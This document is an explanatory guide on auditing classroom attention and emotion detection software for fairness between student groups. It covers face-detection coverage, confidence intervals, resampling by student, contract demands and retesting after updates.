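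The number of labels an audit needs depends on how rare the state is. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) reports that measuring a hit rate of around 80% to within 10 percentage points takes 61 positive cases, and to within 5 takes 245. If students are confused 10% of the time, the audit needs 610 or 2,450 labelled moments in each group. Observers in *Accuracy vs. Availability Heuristic in Multimodal Affect Detection in the Wild* (Bosch, Chen and colleagues) made 3.2 observations a minute. At that pace, one observer would need about 3 hours per group for the smaller number and 13 for the larger. Repeated labels from the same students carry less information, so the actual number needed is higher.

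### Coverage before accuracy

Dropping every moment without a detected face can make an unequal system look fair. Suppose a tutoring program replays a passage when it reads a student as inattentive. The auditors label 100 inattentive moments and 400 attentive ones in each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 95% | 60% |
| Hit rate, only moments with a face | 80% | 80% |
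| Hit rate, all moments | 76% | 48% |
| False alarm rate, only moments with a face | 10% | 10% |
| False alarm rate, all moments, if the program treats a missing face as inattention | 14.5% | 46% |

When the software detects a face, its results look identical for the two groups. Over the whole lesson, it catches 76 of group A's lapses and 48 of group B's. If the vendor treats a missing face as inattention, almost half of group B's attentive moments become false alarms. An auditor can calculate the rows for all moments only if observers or students also labeled the moments when no face was detected.

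Software may find a face in a smaller share of frames in a classroom than its vendor reports. Hallmen and colleagues tested LibreFace, a free toolkit, on a standard collection of pictures and left out those in which it detected no face, which were fewer than 1%. Bishay (2026), in *Benchmarking Facial Action Coding at Scale*, ran the same toolkit on 7,805 videos recorded in uncontrolled conditions, and it found a face in only 83% of frames. Two other toolkits found one in about 95%. Bishay works for iMotions, which sells one of those two, but it is still plausible that LibreFace misses more faces in ordinary video than in clean test pictures.

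An audit can also miss people who are excluded before the test begins, as some participants in eye-tracking studies were when calibration failed. The audit should count every volunteer who could not start and give a reason for each gap in the data. In the physics-game classroom, Bosch and colleagues lost 44 face recordings because of computer crashes and performance problems, which better laptops might fix but better face detection would not.

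Biometrics, the field that recognises people from their faces or fingerprints, has a standard for measuring differences in performance between demographic groups, ISO/IEC 19795-10 (ISO, 2024). Its measures include the "failure-to-acquire rate", the share of attempts that yield no usable sample. The standard does not cover the inference of attention or emotion, but a school could use the same approach to measure how often its software produces no usable reading for students in each group.

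### Testing each stage from outside

Auditors can run most of the necessary checks as ordinary users. According to ISO, the biometric standard likewise requires no detailed knowledge of a system's algorithms, though it does require knowledge of the population's demographics.

| Stage | Test with volunteers | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Face detection | Sit at the usual desk by day and after dark, with and without glasses or a head covering | One group has many more gaps |
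| Gaze estimation | Look at dots in known positions, including the bottom corners | Errors are larger for one group, or all in one direction |
| Facial movements | Rest, read aloud, look down at notes | The software reports smiles or frowns that observers do not see |
| Judgement | Work normally and answer occasional questions about attention | Hit or false alarm rates differ between groups |
| Missing data | Cover the camera for a minute | The status changes to "inattentive" instead of "no reading" |
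| Action | Follow what happens after each flag | Teachers or the program respond differently to the same flag |

Testing in this order helps locate a fault. Some products show only the final status, so the school can test the first and last stages but has to guess at those in between.

Without the underlying scores, a school cannot calculate AUC, ABROCA or MADD, or find out whether another threshold would have worked better for a group. It can still calculate hit rates, false alarm rates and the share of flags that are correct, which measure the product's performance as students will experience it.

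### How much could be chance

Suppose the software catches 8 of 10 confused students in one group. The hit rate is 80%, but ten other students might have given a quite different figure. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of samples. Anglin recommends the Wilson interval, among others, for small samples. With h hits among n cases, and z = 1.96, it is:

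( h + z²/2 ± z × √( h(n − h)/n + z²/4 ) ) / (n + z²)

For 8 hits in 10, that gives (9.92 ± 3.14) / 13.84, or about 49% to 94%. For 80 hits in 100, the hit rate is the same, but the interval narrows to about 71% to 87%. With the smaller sample, an auditor cannot distinguish a detector that misses half of all confused students from one that misses hardly any.

The estimated gap between two groups includes the uncertainty in both groups' rates. If the software catches 80 of 100 confused students in group A and 70 of 100 in group B, the gap is 10 percentage points. Newcombe's method, which combines the two Wilson intervals, gives an interval of −2 to 22 points for that gap.

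#### Gaps that appear from nothing

Choi and colleagues measured how large a gap in error rates between two groups chance can produce. They simulated classifiers that made errors equally often in both groups, repeating each combination of settings 100 times. In one simulation, with 10 students in one group and 990 in the other, the middle 90% of gaps in false alarm rates ran from −11.5 to 18.8 percentage points. A researcher who ran the study once could have reported bias in either direction.

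AUC was even less stable. With a true AUC of 0.6 and one positive case among the ten students, the gaps ranged from −0.56 to 0.40. With four positive cases, they ranged from −0.23 to 0.29. For a better detector, with a true AUC of 0.9 and one positive case, the range was −0.34 to 0.12, so chance produced large gaps against the small group more often than in its favour. This is because AUC cannot exceed 1, so chance can raise the small group's AUC by only 0.1 but can lower it by much more.

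The next test used the real records of 3,630 university students and a model that predicted who would graduate. Among students who dropped out, the model wrongly predicted graduation for 67.9% of women and 61.6% of men. The interval for this gap was −2.8 to 15.3 percentage points. Because it includes zero, the data do not establish a difference, but they also do not rule out a gap of 15 points.

For AUC, which has no such simple formula, Choi and colleagues recommend bootstrapping. The auditor draws a new sample of the same size from the original cases, allowing repeats, recalculates the gap, and does this thousands of times. The spread of the recalculated gaps shows how uncertain the original gap is. Choi and colleagues also suggest bootstrapping for small groups when nobody can collect more data.

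The bootstrap can fail in small groups because resampling cannot add variety that the sample lacks. If the software detected confusion in all 10 of 10 confused students, every resample would also show 10 of 10, and the bootstrap interval would be 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval is 72% to 100%. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that in small combined groups the bootstrap often gives intervals that are undefined or too narrow. When any count is in single digits, *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) uses Bayesian intervals, which start from a prior assumption about the rates and update it with the data. Auditors can also estimate variability from all groups together instead of from each small group alone, which worked well on diabetes data in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional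 subgroups* (2024).

#### Resample students, not frames

Counting frames instead of students makes a sample look much larger than it is, as in the comparison of gaze models. Suppose ten students each provide 100 frames in which they are confused. The software recognises confusion in every frame of eight students and in no frame of the other two, perhaps because of their glasses. Treating the frames as independent gives 800 successes in 1,000, with a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 82%. But the school wants to know how the software will perform on students it has not yet tested. For that purpose the sample is ten students, and eight successes in ten give a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 94%.

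Bootstrapping by frame is the same mistake, since each new sample of 1,000 frames contains nearly the same mixture of the same ten people. The auditor should draw students at random and keep each student's frames together. Hallmen and colleagues resampled children instead of images. Choi and colleagues had one record per student, so they did not face this problem.

Anglin's simulations, which used several texts from each person, suggest a further refinement, drawing people first and then drawing from each person's texts. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 94.7% of the time with this method, compared with 91.7% for drawing only people and keeping all their texts. Both methods included a small correction for extreme rates.

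#### Many comparisons

An auditor who compares enough groups will find some gap by chance. If 56 independent comparisons involved no real differences, a 5% significance test would still flag about three. To limit these false positives, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) used the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. The correction also makes small real gaps even harder to detect. A school with limited data does better to choose three or four comparisons in advance and test any other gaps it notices in the next audit.

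### Limits in place of a verdict

Choi and colleagues want researchers to estimate how large a system's bias is, rather than declare the system "biased" or "not biased". They argue that no useful educational algorithm is entirely free of bias, and that a finding of "no bias" based on a few students may only reflect missing evidence.

This is persuasive for research, but a school still has to decide whether to use the software. Setting limits in advance lets it base that decision on the interval. For example, a school might accept a gap of up to 10 points in hit rates. The software passes that test if the whole interval lies within 10 points of zero, and fails if the whole interval lies beyond 10 points. The interval in the example above, −2 to 22, includes gaps on both sides of the limit, so the result is inconclusive.

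How a school should treat an unclear result depends on the decision in step 1. Borchers suggests that the smallest gap worth detecting should reflect whether an intervention is fail-soft or high-stakes. A school might still try gentle hints after an unclear result if students also have a help button. For misconduct reviews or grades, it should treat an unclear result as a failure. Otherwise a vendor would benefit from running a small test, because small tests rarely give clear results.

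Even with hit rates around 80% and no observed gap, this rule requires about 123 independent positive cases in each group for the interval to stay within 10 points. Few schools have that many students in a minority group, let alone that many who are confused during a test. Borchers therefore suggests pooling data from several sites. One school with 16 hits in 20 cases has an interval of 58% to 92%. Five such schools together have 80 hits in 100, which narrows the interval to 71% to 87%. Schools can share counts without sharing video, but they need to use the same software version, settings and labelling method, and should check that no school's results differ sharply from the others'.

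### What to demand in the contract

A school has the most influence over a vendor before it signs. BSI's *Information technology biometric performance testing and reporting* lists procurement among the uses of the biometric standard, along with thresholds and statements of statistical uncertainty. For attention or emotion software, a school could ask for:

- coverage, hit rates and false alarm rates for each group, with the number of people behind every figure and an interval around it;
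- the age of the people in the training and test data, who labelled them, and which recordings the vendor excluded;
- the threshold, who can change it, and how the product treats a missing face;
- an export of scores, flags and gaps with their times, so that the school can run its own audit;
- permission to test the product and publish the results;
- notice before each update, with a version number, and the right to suspend use or return to the earlier version.

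The question about exclusions should also cover how the vendor prepared the data. *Unveiling Accuracy-Fairness Trade-Offs* (Opoku, Pei and Xing, 2025) grouped students who withdrew from a course with those who failed it, and acknowledges that this choice may have affected the bias it measured. A vendor makes similar choices when it merges "confused" with "frustrated" or drops clips on which its raters disagreed.

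A certificate or a single accuracy figure does not satisfy any of these requests. If a vendor says that its group results are confidential, the school can offer to keep them private. If the vendor has no group results, the school would be running the first such test, on its own students, and should negotiate a price that reflects this.

### Retesting after updates

A software update can change the face detector, the classifier or the threshold without changing what users see on screen. If the product accepts recorded video, a school can keep a small set of labelled recordings, with the students' permission, and run them through each new version. Because the students and lighting are identical, any change in the results comes from the software. The school should compare the results for each group separately, since a version that gains ten hits in group A and loses six in group B is better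 on average but worse for group B.

Each retest should include some new volunteers as well as the fixed recordings, because a vendor that has seen the recordings could tune its product to them. The fairness penalty that Fragkiadakis and colleagues tested narrowed gaps among the students used to choose its settings, but not among new students. A retest is also needed when the cameras, threshold, classroom or language of teaching change, even if the vendor has changed nothing.
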